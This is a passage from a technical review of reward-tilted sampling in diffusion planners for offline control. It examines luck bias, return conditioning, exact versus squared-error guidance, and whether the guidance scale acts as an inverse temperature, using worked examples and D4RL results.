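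We can turn this back into a statement about trajectories. Multiplying the policy's probabilities along a trajectory gives p₀(τ) exp(β Σ(Q(sₜ, aₜ) − v(sₜ))). If we substitute the definition of Q and regroup the terms, the sum becomes J(τ) − L(τ), apart from a constant, where

L(τ) = Σ (v(sₜ₊₁) − E[v(sₜ₊₁)|sₜ, aₜ])

L measures luck by adding up how much better each next state was than the average next state for that action. So the exponential form still holds in a random environment if we exponentiate return minus luck. In the gamble, a win has a return of 3 and luck of 2.25, and a loss has a return of 0 and luck of −0.75. Return minus luck is 0.75 in both cases, which is the expected return of the risky action.

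The corrected version is harder to use in practice because L depends on v, and v depends on β. In principle, it needs a new value function whenever β changes, whereas a planner that tilts by return can use one return predictor at every guidance scale. It also needs an estimate of the average value of the next state for each action, which is hard to get for actions that are rare in the recordings.

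*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) instead weights each deterministic policy by the exponential of its expected return, so it averages over luck before taking the exponential. In its one-step example, which has the same structure as the gamble, an action that yields a reward of 1 with probability r gets a weight of exp(r), whereas the method with optimality variables gives it r·e + (1 − r). For a single decision, Tolpin's weights agree with entropy-regularized control, which is KL-regularized control with a uniform prior over actions. The two can differ when the agent may return to the same state, because a sampled policy always takes the same action there, while an entropy-regularized controller samples a new one at each visit. Tolpin estimates expected returns by running policies in a simulator, which a planner with only a fixed set of recordings cannot do.

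### Conditioning only on what the actor controls

Planners that take a requested return as input have a related problem. Researchers have studied it most closely in the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from the history and the requested return. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) places the diffusion planner of Ajay and colleagues in the same family.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case in which one action returns 100 with probability 0.01 and another always returns 10. A model conditioned on a return of 100 always picks the first action, because every recorded trajectory with that return began that way, and its average return is 1. More data does not help. Paster and colleagues describe a game where a safe action always returns 1. Even with unlimited data, a model conditioned on a return of 1 still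 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, because the examples with that return include the successful gambles but not the failed ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes this as a fundamental limitation of the approach.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve a requested goal if and only if, once we know the preceding states and actions, learning that a trajectory reached the goal gives no further information about the environment's transitions. Return fails this condition in the gamble because a return of 3 implies that the robot won, but the average return over all trajectories with the same action satisfies it.

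ESPER builds such a quantity in three stages. First, it sorts the trajectories into clusters, training the sorting network against a second network that tries to predict the next state, so that cluster membership contains as little information as possible about luck. It then computes the average return of each cluster, and finally trains a policy that takes this average as its target return. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where making a 128 tile counts as a win, ESPER won 81% of games at its best setting. The Decision Transformer won 57%, and did not improve when its training data grew from 5% of the dataset to all 5 million frames.

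The same condition would fix the exponential tilt. If we replace J with a quantity independent of the environment's chance events, every possible next state gets the same average weight, so the tilt doesn't change the dynamics. Tilting the gamble by 1 for safe and 0.75 for risky gives the KL-regularized answer, 56% safe.

Such a quantity is hard to obtain. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics, and Paster and colleagues warn that its adversarial training is sensitive to settings and that the clusters can vary from run to run. Yang and colleagues object that ESPER does not account for random rewards, and that it merges two quite different behaviours into one policy if they have the same average return. They condition on a learned code for the future instead of a return, and penalize the code for containing information about upcoming rewards or states beyond what the history and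 action already provide. When planning, they draw many codes and use the one with the highest predicted return.

They prove that this prediction equals the return the policy will earn if the data match the environment and training is perfect. On a slippery grid world, their method and the Decision Transformer did about equally well when the data were close to expert. With poor data, their method still learned reasonable policies, while the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation. They concede that their method does not solve "stitching", the joining of good parts of different trajectories, which is one of Diffuser's strengths.

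*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* attributes the failures to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the objective used for evaluation. When the two agree, it finds that conditioning on success is a cautious form of policy improvement, whose weakness is that it changes the policy too little when actions have little influence on the outcome. In the gamble, the result depends heavily on the criterion. If a trajectory counts as a success with probability J/3, the chance of success is proportional to expected return, and conditioning on success selects the safe action 57% of the time. With an exponential criterion at β = 1, it selects the safe action 32% of the time.

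### Replanning and averaged predictions

In a deterministic environment, replanning after every action preserves the correspondence if the samples are exact and every plan ends at the same final timestep. This is because drawing each action from pβ given the previous actions is equivalent to drawing a whole trajectory from pβ. In practice, every plan has the same length, so each new plan ends one step later than the last, and the overall behaviour need not follow any single tilted distribution.

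In a random environment, replanning replaces the lucky states in the plan with the states the robot actually reaches. The executed behaviour then follows the true dynamics, but its policy still comes from the tilt. Replanning cannot help with the gamble because the outcome immediately follows the only decision, and the 0.83 in the table already allows for replanning. If the robot faces the same gamble again, the new plan is as optimistic as the old one, however often the robot has lost.

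Replanning helps when the robot can recover from bad luck. Suppose the risky action leads to a door that is open one time in four, with a reward of 3 behind it. If the door is closed, the robot can turn back and get a reward of 0.5. A robot that sticks to its original plan averages 0.75. One that replans and turns back averages 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.125, which is more than the reward for the safe action. Janner and colleagues ran their maze plans from start to finish without replanning, which is reasonable in a deterministic maze but would leave a robot at the closed door.

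The return predictor can also remove some of the optimism. A network trained by squared error learns the average return of the recorded trajectories that match its input. If the array recorded the choice in the gamble but not the result, the network would learn 0.75 for risky and 1 for safe, and tilting by its output would again give the KL-regularized answer. This happens whenever luck affects the reward but the plan doesn't record how.

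When the plan's states do reflect luck, the network averages over it only partially. In a very noisy array, the network can hardly distinguish a win from a loss, so its output is close to the average of the two. As the noise decreases, its output moves towards the return of the particular outcome in the plan. The gradient also acts on the plan's states, so guidance can still push the plan towards states that only luck would bring about.

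## What guidance would sample the tilted distribution exactly?

To sample the tilted distribution exactly, the guidance has to average exp(βJ), where J is the return, over the finished plans that a noised plan could become, then take the logarithm and the gradient. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen et al., 2023) proves this and trains a network to approximate the result. Diffuser's return predictor instead averages J itself over those plans.

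Write x₀ for a finished plan and x_t for the same plan after adding noise at level t. For a fixed β, the exact guidance is

G_t(x_t) = ∇ log E[exp(βJ(x₀)) | x_t]

where the expectation runs over the finished plans that unguided denoising could produce from x_t.

### The proof

To generate plans from pβ, a diffusion sampler needs the score of noised plans from pβ. It already has the score of noised plans from the prior, so the guidance must supply the difference. Let p_t be the density of noised plans when the finished plans come from the prior, and pβ,t the density when they come from pβ. Both use the same noising distribution, q(x_t|x₀).

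1. By definition, pβ,t(x_t) = (1/Z) ∫ q(x_t|x₀) p₀(x₀) exp(βJ(x₀)) dx₀.
2. By Bayes' rule, q(x_t|x₀) p₀(x₀) = p_t(x_t) p(x₀|x_t). The factor p_t(x_t) does not depend on x₀, so it comes out of the integral, leaving pβ,t(x_t) = p_t(x_t) E[exp(βJ(x₀)) | x_t] / Z.
3. Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x_t. Z is a constant and disappears:

∇ log pβ,t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log E[exp(βJ(x₀)) | x_t]

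Adding the last term, G_t, to the score gives exact samples if the learned score is accurate, the denoising steps are small, and the starting noise has erased the plan almost completely.

In the fork example, 90% of the recorded runs turn left, and the right-hand corridor has a return one unit higher. Let u be the probability, given x_t, that the finished plan turns right. The average of exp(βJ) is then 1 − u + u·exp(β). When the array is almost pure noise, u is about 0.1 whatever the array contains, so at β = 5 the average is about 15.7 everywhere. Its gradient is therefore nearly zero, and so is the exact guidance. As the noise falls, u starts to depend on the array, and the guidance pushes towards arrays with a higher u. By the end, x_t determines the plan, so the average is exp(βJ(x_t)) and the guidance is β∇J(x_t).

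Between these extremes, the expectation is hard to compute because a direct estimate would require sampling many finished plans from x_t at every denoising step.

### Averaging the return instead of its exponential

The usual shortcut is the gradient of βE[J | x_t], where a return predictor trained with squared error estimates the expectation. Lu and colleagues count Diffuser among the methods that use it.

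The exponential is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms,

log E[exp(βJ) | x_t] ≥ βE[J | x_t]

The shortcut therefore underestimates the exact quantity unless x_t already determines the return. At the start of sampling on the fork with β = 5, the exact value is 2.76 and the shortcut gives 0.5. Lu and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, in terms of energy (negative return), but their conclusion that the shortcut is inexact still holds.

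For small β the gap is about (β²/2) Var[J | x_t]. It also grows with noise because, on average, the return is more uncertain given a noisier array. Guidance uses only the gradient, so a gap that is the same at every x_t doesn't affect it. If the prior is Gaussian and the return is linear, the gap is constant and the shortcut gives the exact guidance. Recordings that contain several distinct ways of doing a task are not Gaussian, and for them the gap varies from one array to the next.

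On the fork, we can work out what the error does to the finished plans. During unguided sampling, u moves up and down at random with no average drift. Over one short step, let v be the variance of its change. Squared-error guidance shifts the array along the gradient of βu, which raises the average change in u from zero to βv. With this drift, the average of exp(−2βu) stays constant throughout sampling. It starts at exp(−0.2β), because u starts at 0.1. At the end u is 0 or 1, so if the planner turns right with probability P, the average is 1 − P + P·exp(−2β). Setting the two equal gives

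P = (1 − exp(−0.2β)) / (1 − exp(−2β))

| β | Turns right under exact guidance | Turns right under squared-error guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 21% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 36% |
| 5 | 94% | 63% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 86% |

At β = 1 the shortcut is nearly right, but at β = 5 the planner turns left more than six times as often as it should. The squared-error push is too weak early and too strong later. When u is 0.1, the exact push at β = 5 is 1.9 times the squared-error push. By the time u reaches 0.5, the squared-error push is 2.5 times too strong, but many plans have already settled on the left. Multiplying the guidance by a constant could restore the 94%, but it could not make the push correct at every stage.

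Classifier guidance for images is exact when the goal is a class and β = 1. A classifier trained on noised images learns the probability of the class given x_t, which is the average of the class probability over the possible finished images. The gradient of the log of this probability is therefore the exact guidance, as Lu and colleagues note. Diffuser's guidance is not exact because it replaces the classifier with a regression on return.

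### Scoring the average plan

Training-free methods, such as diffusion posterior sampling, don't need a return predictor for noised plans. They use the denoiser's noise prediction to calculate an estimate of the average finished plan, E[x₀ | x_t]. They then put this estimate into the ordinary return function J and use the gradient of βJ(E[x₀ | x_t]). J can be any differentiable return function, including one chosen after training.

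The return of an average plan can be very different from the average return. At the fork, the average of a left turn and a right turn is a plan that goes straight into the wall. Its return doesn't show which corridor is better, and the training data for a learned J may not include such plans. Depending on the shape of J, the return of the average plan can be above or below E[J | x_t], so Jensen's inequality doesn't determine the direction of the total error in general. If J is linear, the two are equal, and this method makes the same error as squared-error guidance.

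Lu and colleagues derive both shortcuts as successive approximations. They first replace the exponential in the exact guidance with the first two terms of its Taylor series, which gives squared-error guidance. They then replace J with a linear approximation around the average plan, which gives the training-free version. Both approximations are accurate near the end of sampling, when the possible finished plans are close together. At higher noise the plans spread out, and a larger β multiplies any error in the return.

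In *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) measured the error on two-dimensional data. They estimated the true log-average by finishing each noised sample 1,000 times, then compared it with the reward at the average finished sample. Using the reward at that average gave estimates with high bias and variance, which generally got worse as the noise increased. Using the reward from a single completion had the same problem. Diffuser's guidance shifts the plan most in the early steps, where these estimates are worst.

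*Variational Control for Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Pandey, Sofian and colleagues, 2025) treats training-free guidance as a control problem with a cost on the finished sample, and reports state-of-the-art results on reconstructing images from degraded measurements.

### Contrastive energy prediction

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to change how the guidance network is trained. Their method, contrastive energy prediction, compares plans within a batch:

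1. Take K finished plans from the prior and compute the return of each.
2. Add noise at the same level t to all of them.
3. Give each plan a label, exp(βJ) divided by the sum of exp(βJ) over the batch. The labels add up to one.
4. Have the network output a number f for each noised plan, and convert these numbers into shares in the same way, exp(f) divided by the sum of exp(f).
5. Adjust the network to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σ label × log(share).

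If four plans start from the fork, one of them turns right, and β = 2, the label is 0.71 for the plan that turns right and 0.10 for each plan that turns left.

The network receives only the noised plans, and finished plans with very different labels can produce very similar noised plans. At best, it can give each noised plan a share proportional to the average weight of the finished plans that could have produced it. So exp(f) becomes proportional to E[exp(βJ) | x_t], and the gradient of f is the exact guidance. The unknown constant of proportionality cancels in step 4 and does not affect the gradient.

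The proof uses the raw weights exp(βJ) as labels and assumes unlimited data and network capacity. Dividing them by the batch total introduces a bias, which shrinks as K grows. Lu and colleagues accept this bias because raw exponentials can make training unstable. In their control experiments K was only 16 or 32, so the guidance they tested was approximate too. Because β is part of the labels, changing it also requires training a new network. A squared-error network can be reused by multiplying its output by a different β.

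### The D4RL comparison

Lu and colleagues tested the guidance on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets for offline control. The locomotion tasks reward simulated robots for running forward, and the AntMaze tasks reward a four-legged robot for finding its way through a maze. These are the average normalized scores from 2023:

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive energy prediction | 86.6 | 78.3 |
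| Squared error on return | 68.0 | 46.4 |
| Squared error on exponentiated return | 58.1 | 24.5 |
| Best of 50 unguided samples | 76.9 | 63.0 |

Exactness may not explain all of the large gap between contrastive and squared-error guidance. Fitting the exponential of the return by squared error is also exact in theory, because the network learns the average of exp(βJ) directly, yet it scored lowest of all. Lu and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability, since exponentiating a noisy estimate of return makes it much noisier. So part of the contrastive method's advantage probably comes from using labels that stay between zero and one.

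The tuning also favours the contrastive method. Lu and colleagues chose a separate guidance multiplier for each dataset, usually above 1. For the squared-error run they changed only the training objective, so the multipliers stayed the same. Diffuser, which uses squared-error guidance on whole plans, averages 75.3 on locomotion in the same paper, well above the 68.0 in the table. The figures for the best of 50 samples also need checking, because they are identical to the averages the paper gives for another method, implicit Q-learning.

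Their two-dimensional examples are a cleaner test, since the multiplier was fixed at 1 and the target distribution was known. Samples from contrastive guidance matched the target more closely than samples from squared-error or posterior-mean guidance, especially at large β. This agrees with the theory, although the comparison is by eye, from scatter plots.

The diffusion model in the D4RL experiments also generates one action for the current state instead of a whole trajectory. The guidance replaces J with Q(s, a), a learned estimate of the total future reward after that action. The target, π₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s, a)), avoids most of the tilt's bias towards lucky outcomes, although this Q leaves out the penalties for later steps. The scores are therefore only indirect evidence about planners that generate 32 timesteps at once. The theorem also applies to those planners, and their errors could be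 larger because a noised plan leaves many more decisions undetermined than a noised action does.

### Adding the weight to the data

Tagle, Ruiz-del-Solar and Tobar (2025), in *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtain exact guidance without a separate guidance network. They compute a weight for every recorded action, for example exp(βQ), append it to the action, and train an ordinary diffusion model on the longer array. Given a noised array, the denoiser predicts the average noise-free value of every entry, including the weight. Its prediction for the weight is the expectation in the theorem, and the gradient of the logarithm of that prediction is the guidance.

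The method uses the same posterior mean as the training-free methods but avoids their error, which comes from applying a nonlinear return function to the average plan. Tagle and colleagues apply the nonlinear function before adding noise, and afterwards only read off one entry of the array. Reading off an entry is linear, so averaging before or after it gives the same result.

The planner has to differentiate through the denoiser at every step, which slows sampling, and Q must still be learned beforehand. The largest difficulty is again the exponential. At β = 5 the weight of a right turn at the fork is 148 times that of a left turn, and a denoiser must fit both values in the same entry. On D4RL locomotion, exponential weights averaged 69.9, while a smooth, bounded weight averaged 75.5. Tagle and colleagues suspect that exponential weights make training unstable, and used the bounded weight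 for their main results, along with an adjustable guidance scale. Those results therefore don't come from sampling a reward-tilted distribution at any β. They also scored below the contrastive method, 75.5 against 86.6 on locomotion and 75.1 against 78.3 on AntMaze. On a two-dimensional spiral, samples generated with exponential weights did closely resemble the tilted target at several values of β.

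### Reweighting and searching

We can also leave the guidance inexact and correct the samples. The simplest version draws N plans without guidance, gives each the weight exp(βJ), and picks among them in proportion to the weights. As N grows, the distribution of the picked plans converges to pβ. This method needs no gradients and no network for noised plans, and changing β only means recomputing the weights. But when high returns are rare under the prior, a few plans carry almost all the weight. If 100 plans from the fork include 10 right turns, then at β = 5 the weighted set has an effective sample size of only about 11.

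Sequential Monte Carlo spreads the selection over the denoising steps. It keeps a population of partly denoised plans, called particles, and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the rest. Lu's lecture notes describe how to combine this with approximate guidance. Let ĥ(x_t) be any estimate of E[exp(βJ) | x_t], for instance the exponential of a squared-error network's output times β. The sampler favours next steps with a high ĥ, and then multiplies each particle's weight by a correction:

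correction = (average of ĥ over the unguided next steps) / (ĥ at the current step)

If ĥ were exact, the numerator and denominator would be equal and every correction would be 1. Where ĥ is too high at the current step, the correction is below 1 and removes the excess. The final weights use the true exp(βJ), so with enough particles the samples follow pβ even when the guidance is wrong. A poor ĥ makes the weights more uneven, so the sampler needs more particles. Jain and colleagues point out that with a limited number of particles, repeated copying reduces diversity. In their tests on images of cars, two such samplers produced only a narrow range of pictures.

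Diffusion tree sampling, the method of Jain and colleagues, keeps the results of earlier runs. Each node of its tree is a partly denoised sample, and each branch is one possible denoising step. Starting from pure noise, the algorithm moves down the tree, choosing each branch with probability proportional to exp(βV), where V is its current estimate of the branch's value. When it reaches a node with room for another branch, it adds one, denoises to the end, and computes the reward of the finished sample. It then updates the values on the way back up:

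V(parent) = (1/β) log (average of exp(βV) over its branches)

This is the same log-average as in Todorov's equation. βV converges to log E[exp(βJ) | x_t], whose gradient is the exact guidance. The tree search chooses branches directly from the values, so it never computes that gradient. Jain and colleagues prove that for bounded rewards the samples converge to pβ as the number of runs goes to infinity.

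With a budget of a million calls to the diffusion model, the tree generated samples of a chosen handwritten digit whose Fréchet distance from real images of that digit was 0.014, where lower is better. The best competing method, a particle sampler with gradient guidance, scored 0.039, and guidance by the average finished image scored 0.359.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on images, text and two-dimensional data, but not on control. Once the tree is built, drawing samples from it requires no more calls to the model, although samples start to repeat when draws far outnumber leaves. That suits generating thousands of images of the same digit. But a robot that replans after every action needs one plan from each new state, and a tree built for the previous state does not directly apply. The four-legged robot of Huang and colleagues would have only 20 milliseconds per control step to build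 a new one. For rewards known in advance, Jain and colleagues suggest adding a learned value network to the search. This network would estimate the same log-average as one trained by contrastive energy prediction.

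## Does raising the guidance scale lower the temperature?

Raising the guidance scale usually concentrates a planner's samples on plans with higher return, as lowering the temperature would. But the samples generally don't follow the reward-tilted distribution at a lower temperature, even if the guidance was exact before the scale was raised.

Suppose a planner has the exact guidance for β = 1 and multiplies it by a scale s. The term it adds to the score is

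s ∇ log E[exp(J) | x_t]

To sample the tilted distribution at β = s, it would have to add

∇ log E[exp(sJ) | x_t]

In the second expression, s is inside the average. The two expressions are equal when s = 1. They are also equal when no noise remains, because x_t then determines the plan and both reduce to s∇J. Otherwise they generally differ.

Lu and colleagues treat s and β as separate settings for this reason. The scale s changes only the length of the push, while β changes the weights exp(βJ) that the possible finished plans have in the average, so it can also change the direction. If a noised plan could still become one of many decent plans or one of a few excellent ones, a large β pushes it towards the excellent ones, whereas raising s with β = 1 pushes it harder in the same direction as before.

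When the return varies little among the possible finished plans, the gap is approximately

log E[exp(sJ) | x_t] − s log E[exp(J) | x_t] ≈ (s(s − 1)/2) Var[J | x_t]

For s above 1, the exact guidance therefore includes a pull towards arrays whose return is still uncertain, which scaled guidance omits. The omission has no effect when the prior is Gaussian and the return is linear, because the variance is then the same for every x_t. A scale of s then gives exactly β = s.

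Diffuser's guidance uses the average return instead of the average of the exponentiated return. Multiplying the average return by s is the same as multiplying each return by s before averaging, so s and β are the same setting for Diffuser. However, the guidance is inexact at every value of s, including 1.

In their D4RL experiments, Lu and colleagues trained the guidance network with β = 3 for every task, then tuned s. They chose s = 1, where their theorem applies, for only one of 15 datasets, and s = 10, the largest value they tried, for two of the running tasks. In simple two-dimensional problems, changing β alone was enough. Lu and colleagues suspect that in harder problems the guidance network is not expressive enough to learn the sharper guidance that a large β requires, so a larger s has to compensate. If so, s partly reflects the network's weakness, and β × s = 3 × 10 = 30 would be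 a poor estimate of the inverse temperature for those two tasks.

### Scaling at the fork

At the fork, 10% of the recorded runs turn right, and turning right has a reward one unit higher. Let u again be the probability, given the noised plan, that the finished plan turns right. The β = 5 guidance is 6.4 times the β = 1 guidance when u is 0.1, 2.1 times when u is 0.5 and 1.6 times when u is 0.9. Multiplying the β = 1 guidance by a constant 5 therefore makes it too weak at first, when u is near 0.1, and too strong later, as u rises.

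For a sampler that adds fresh noise and takes small steps, we can calculate the result as before. Under the scaled guidance, the average of (1 + (e − 1)u)^(1−2s) stays constant throughout sampling. Equating its values at the start and the end gives the probability of turning right:

P = (1 − 1.172^(1−2s)) / (1 − e^(1−2s))

where 1.172 is the average of exp(J) under the prior.

| s | Turns right under the tilt at β = s | Turns right under scaled guidance | β that would give the same result |
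|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 1 |
| 2 | 45% | 40% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 94% | 76% | 3.4 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 95% | 5.2 |

The last column is an effective inverse temperature. It always exists here because the fork has only two outcomes, so one number describes the whole distribution. Raising s lowers the effective temperature, but by less than it would if s were the inverse temperature.

The size and direction of the error depend on the prior. If 38% of the recorded runs turned right, scaled guidance would match the tilt at every s. If more than 38% turned right, scaling above 1 would produce too many right turns instead of too few.

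### A worked calculation with a Gaussian prior

With more than two outcomes, there may be no effective temperature. In this calculation, a plan is a single number x, the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the return is J = −(x − c)²/2, which is highest at x = c. The planner has the exact guidance for β = 1 and multiplies it by s.

Noising multiplies the plan by a signal level a and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 − a², so a = 0 gives pure noise and a = 1 gives the finished plan.

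1. Given a noised plan x, the finished plan is Gaussian with mean ax and variance 1 − a². Averaging exp(J) over it gives a constant times exp(−(ax − c)²/(2(2 − a²))).
2. The gradient of the logarithm of this average is the exact guidance for β = 1, which is −a(ax − c)/(2 − a²).
3. A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, follows dx/da = (x + score)/a. The prior's score is −x, which cancels the x and leaves only the guidance:

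   dx/da = −s(ax − c)/(2 − a²), with a going from 0 to 1

4. This equation is linear in x, so the samples stay Gaussian. The distance between any two paths shrinks by a factor of 2^(−s/2), so the final variance is 2^(−s). The final mean is sc times the integral of (2 − a²)^(−1−s/2) from 0 to 1.

The true tilt at β = s has mean sc/(1 + s) and variance 1/(1 + s). The table also gives results for a stochastic sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step.

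| s | Deterministic: mean, variance | Stochastic: mean, variance | True tilt at β = s: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50c, 1/2 | 0.50c, 0.50 | 0.50c, 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.81c, 1/4 | 0.75c, 0.29 | 0.67c, 1/3 |
| 3 | 1.00c, 1/8 | 0.88c, 0.19 | 0.75c, 1/4 |
| 4 | 1.11c, 1/16 | 0.94c, 0.14 | 0.80c, 1/5 |

Scaling over-sharpens here, since the samples are more concentrated than the tilted distribution at β = s and their mean has moved further. The samples don't match the tilted distribution at any other β either. With the deterministic sampler at s = 2, the variance of 1/4 matches β = 3, but the tilted distribution at β = 3 has a mean of 0.75c, not 0.81c. At s = 3 the mean is exactly c, the optimum, which the mean of the tilted distribution reaches only as β goes to infinity. Above s = 3 the mean passes c, which is impossible for any tilted distribution in this problem. It peaks at about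 1.20c near s = 7 and then moves slowly back towards c.

With the stochastic sampler, the mean is (1 − 2^(−s))c and never reaches c. But the mean and the variance still correspond to different temperatures. At s = 4, the mean gives β = 15 and the variance gives β ≈ 6.

The cause is the omitted pull towards uncertain returns. In this problem the return is more uncertain the further ax is from c, so the pull would have moved samples away from the optimum. To convert the β = 1 guidance into the exact guidance for another β, we have to multiply it by

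β(2 − a²) / (1 + β(1 − a²))

For β = 4 this multiplier starts at 1.6 and reaches 4 only at the end, so a constant scale of 4 is too strong until then. A planner that varied its scale by this formula would sample the tilted distribution exactly. No such schedule exists at the fork, because the right multiplier depends on u, which differs between arrays at the same noise level.

In this problem, Diffuser's guidance over-sharpens the distribution even at a scale of 1. With a stochastic sampler, guiding with the gradient of the average return produces samples with mean (1 − e^(−s))c and variance (1 − e^(−2s))/(2s). At s = 1 these are 0.63c and 0.43, compared with 0.50c and 0.50 for the tilted distribution.

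### Theorems on classifier-free guidance

Most of the theory on this question concerns classifier-free guidance. There, the scale ω multiplies the exact guidance at β = 1 for a "return" of log p(y | τ), where y is the requested label. ω therefore plays the role of s, and the intended target is the prior times p(y | τ)^ω.

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) traces the failure to the order of two operations. The target requires tilting the distribution before adding noise, but the guided score comes from adding noise first. The results differ at any noise level above zero.

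Chidambaram and colleagues' simplest example has two classes that never overlap. The label probability is then 1 for every sample of the requested class and 0 for every other sample. Raising it to any positive power ω leaves it unchanged, so the target distribution is the same for every positive ω. Yet the guided samples move away from the other class and gather at the far edge of their own. The paper proves this for the deterministic sampler when the classes occupy the intervals [α₁, α₂] and [−α₂, −α₁]. For the positive class, with w = ω − 1, the probability that a sample falls outside a neighborhood of the outer edge α₂ decreases exponentially in w, and the neighborhood shrinks as w grows.

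They prove a similar result for overlapping classes, Gaussians of variance 1 centred on 1 and −1. For large enough w, nearly all guided samples for the first class lie beyond √w. The target also moves outwards, but only about as fast as ½ log w. At w = 100 it peaks near 2.5, while √w is 10.

These results assume a perfect score. With an imperfect one, strong guidance can also take samples out of the prior's support, which tilting the prior cannot do. In the example with separate intervals, a sample's path first overshoots the edge and then returns. There is hardly any training data beyond the edge, so errors in the learned score there barely affect the training loss. Chidambaram and colleagues construct cases in which an arbitrarily small average error stops the path from returning once w is large enough. They suggest using the largest scale at which the path does not overshoot.

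Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that the outcome also depends on the sampler. Without guidance, the deterministic and stochastic samplers generate the same distribution. With guidance they don't, and neither generates the target. Their proof uses a Gaussian problem equivalent to the worked calculation with c = 0, except that every variance is twice as large. As ω grows, the deterministic variance shrinks exponentially, while the stochastic variance shrinks roughly as 1/ω. (Their text describes the stochastic variance as about twice the target's for large ω, but their formulas give about half.)

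They also prove what the stochastic sampler is doing. In the limit of small steps, each guided step is equivalent to two moves:

1. a deterministic denoising step towards the conditional distribution, as if ω were 1
2. a step of Langevin dynamics towards the noised-then-tilted distribution with exponent 2ω − 1.

Langevin dynamics moves a sample along a score while adding noise, and with enough steps it reaches the distribution that the score describes. Guided sampling takes only one such step before the noise level changes, so it generally doesn't reach that distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran expect that alternating denoising with Langevin steps would approximately sample the intended distribution. This would set the temperature directly but would require more calls to the network.

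The answer can be different for discrete data. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) studies models that generate a sequence by filling in masked positions. Assuming perfect scores and no error from finite steps, it proves that guidance samples exactly from the target if the sequence has one position. If the classes don't overlap, the scale has no effect on the samples, unlike in the continuous example of Chidambaram and colleagues. With two positions, guidance does not always sample from the target.

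To see why, suppose the first position can be A or B, with equal probability. After A, the finished sequence has the requested label with probability 0.5, regardless of the second position. After B, that probability is either 1 or 0, depending on the second position, and the two cases are equally likely. Both choices average 0.5, so a guided sampler that fills the first position first is equally likely to choose A or B at every scale. At ω = 3, the target gives A a weight of 0.5³ = 0.125 and B an average weight of (1³ + 0³)/2 = 0.5, so B has a probability of 80% under the target. The results differ because the guided sampler averages the probabilities before raising them to a power, while the target averages them afterward. A planner faces a similar choice whenever an early decision leaves the return uncertain.

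Two analyses from 2026 describe the guided samples more precisely. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive an exact formula for the deterministic sampler. The density of the guided samples is proportional to the target density times

exp(−½ ω(ω − 1) ∫ g² ‖conditional score − unconditional score‖² dt)

where the integral follows the path that leads to the sample and g² is the rate at which noising adds variance. For ω above 1, this factor makes a sample less likely if its path crosses regions where the two scores differ strongly. It disappears at ω = 0 and ω = 1, and has no effect if the difference between the scores is the same everywhere, which includes the case of a Gaussian prior with a linear return.

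The formula agrees with the worked calculation. With c = 0 and s = 2, the target is proportional to exp(−3x²/2) and the path factor is exp(−x²/2). Their product is exp(−2x²), a Gaussian with variance 1/4, as in the table.

Jiang and Ma also point out that the noise rate in standard samplers varies by a factor of about 100, so a constant guidance scale gives far more weight to the noisiest steps. They propose a schedule that evens out this weighting and reduces guidance near the start and end of sampling. In image models, the schedule reduced the oversaturated colours that strong guidance causes. However, it was designed to improve images and does not make the samples follow the target distribution.

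Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solve a case with several clusters. Their conditional model is a mixture of Gaussians whose centres are equally far from the middle. Their unconditional model is a single Gaussian, on the grounds that unconditional models are cruder in practice. In their solution, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the middle by ω and pulls samples towards the sample that the sampler would generate from zero initial noise. They found signs of both effects in large image models.

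In one of their examples, the conditional model has clusters at −3 and 3 and the unconditional model is centred on 0, all with variance 1. At ω = 3 the target has clusters at −9 and 9, still with variance 1. By their formula, the median sample in the right-hand cluster is at about 8.1, and the cluster is wider than the target's. Scaling therefore has too weak an effect here, as it did at the fork. The omitted pull would have moved samples outwards, because the label's log probability rises faster further out.

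### The case for an effective temperature

Two recent papers identify the guidance scale with an inverse temperature, one exactly and the other approximately. In *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) start with an image model and a copy fine-tuned to score well on a reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original. At each step, their sampler combines the two models' outputs, with weight 1 − w on the original and w on the fine-tuned copy. They state that this is mathematically equivalent to dividing the coefficient of the KL penalty by w, which would multiply the inverse temperature β by w. They repeat the claim in the version published at ICML 2026.

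The argument requires that the fine-tuned model has reached the optimum of its control problem, so that it generates the tilted distribution pβ. The difference between the two models' scores is then the exact guidance for β, and the method is the scaled exact guidance discussed above, with scale w. Jin and colleagues observe that the combined score becomes the score of the tilted distribution at wβ as the noise vanishes, and conclude that the samples follow that distribution.

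The last step does not hold in general. In the worked calculation, the guided score at zero noise is exactly the score of the tilt at β = s, but the samples have a different mean and variance from the tilt. The sampler spends only a short time at low noise, so the final distribution also depends on the earlier steps. The conclusion would hold if the sampler ran Langevin dynamics at the lowest noise level for long enough to remove that dependence.

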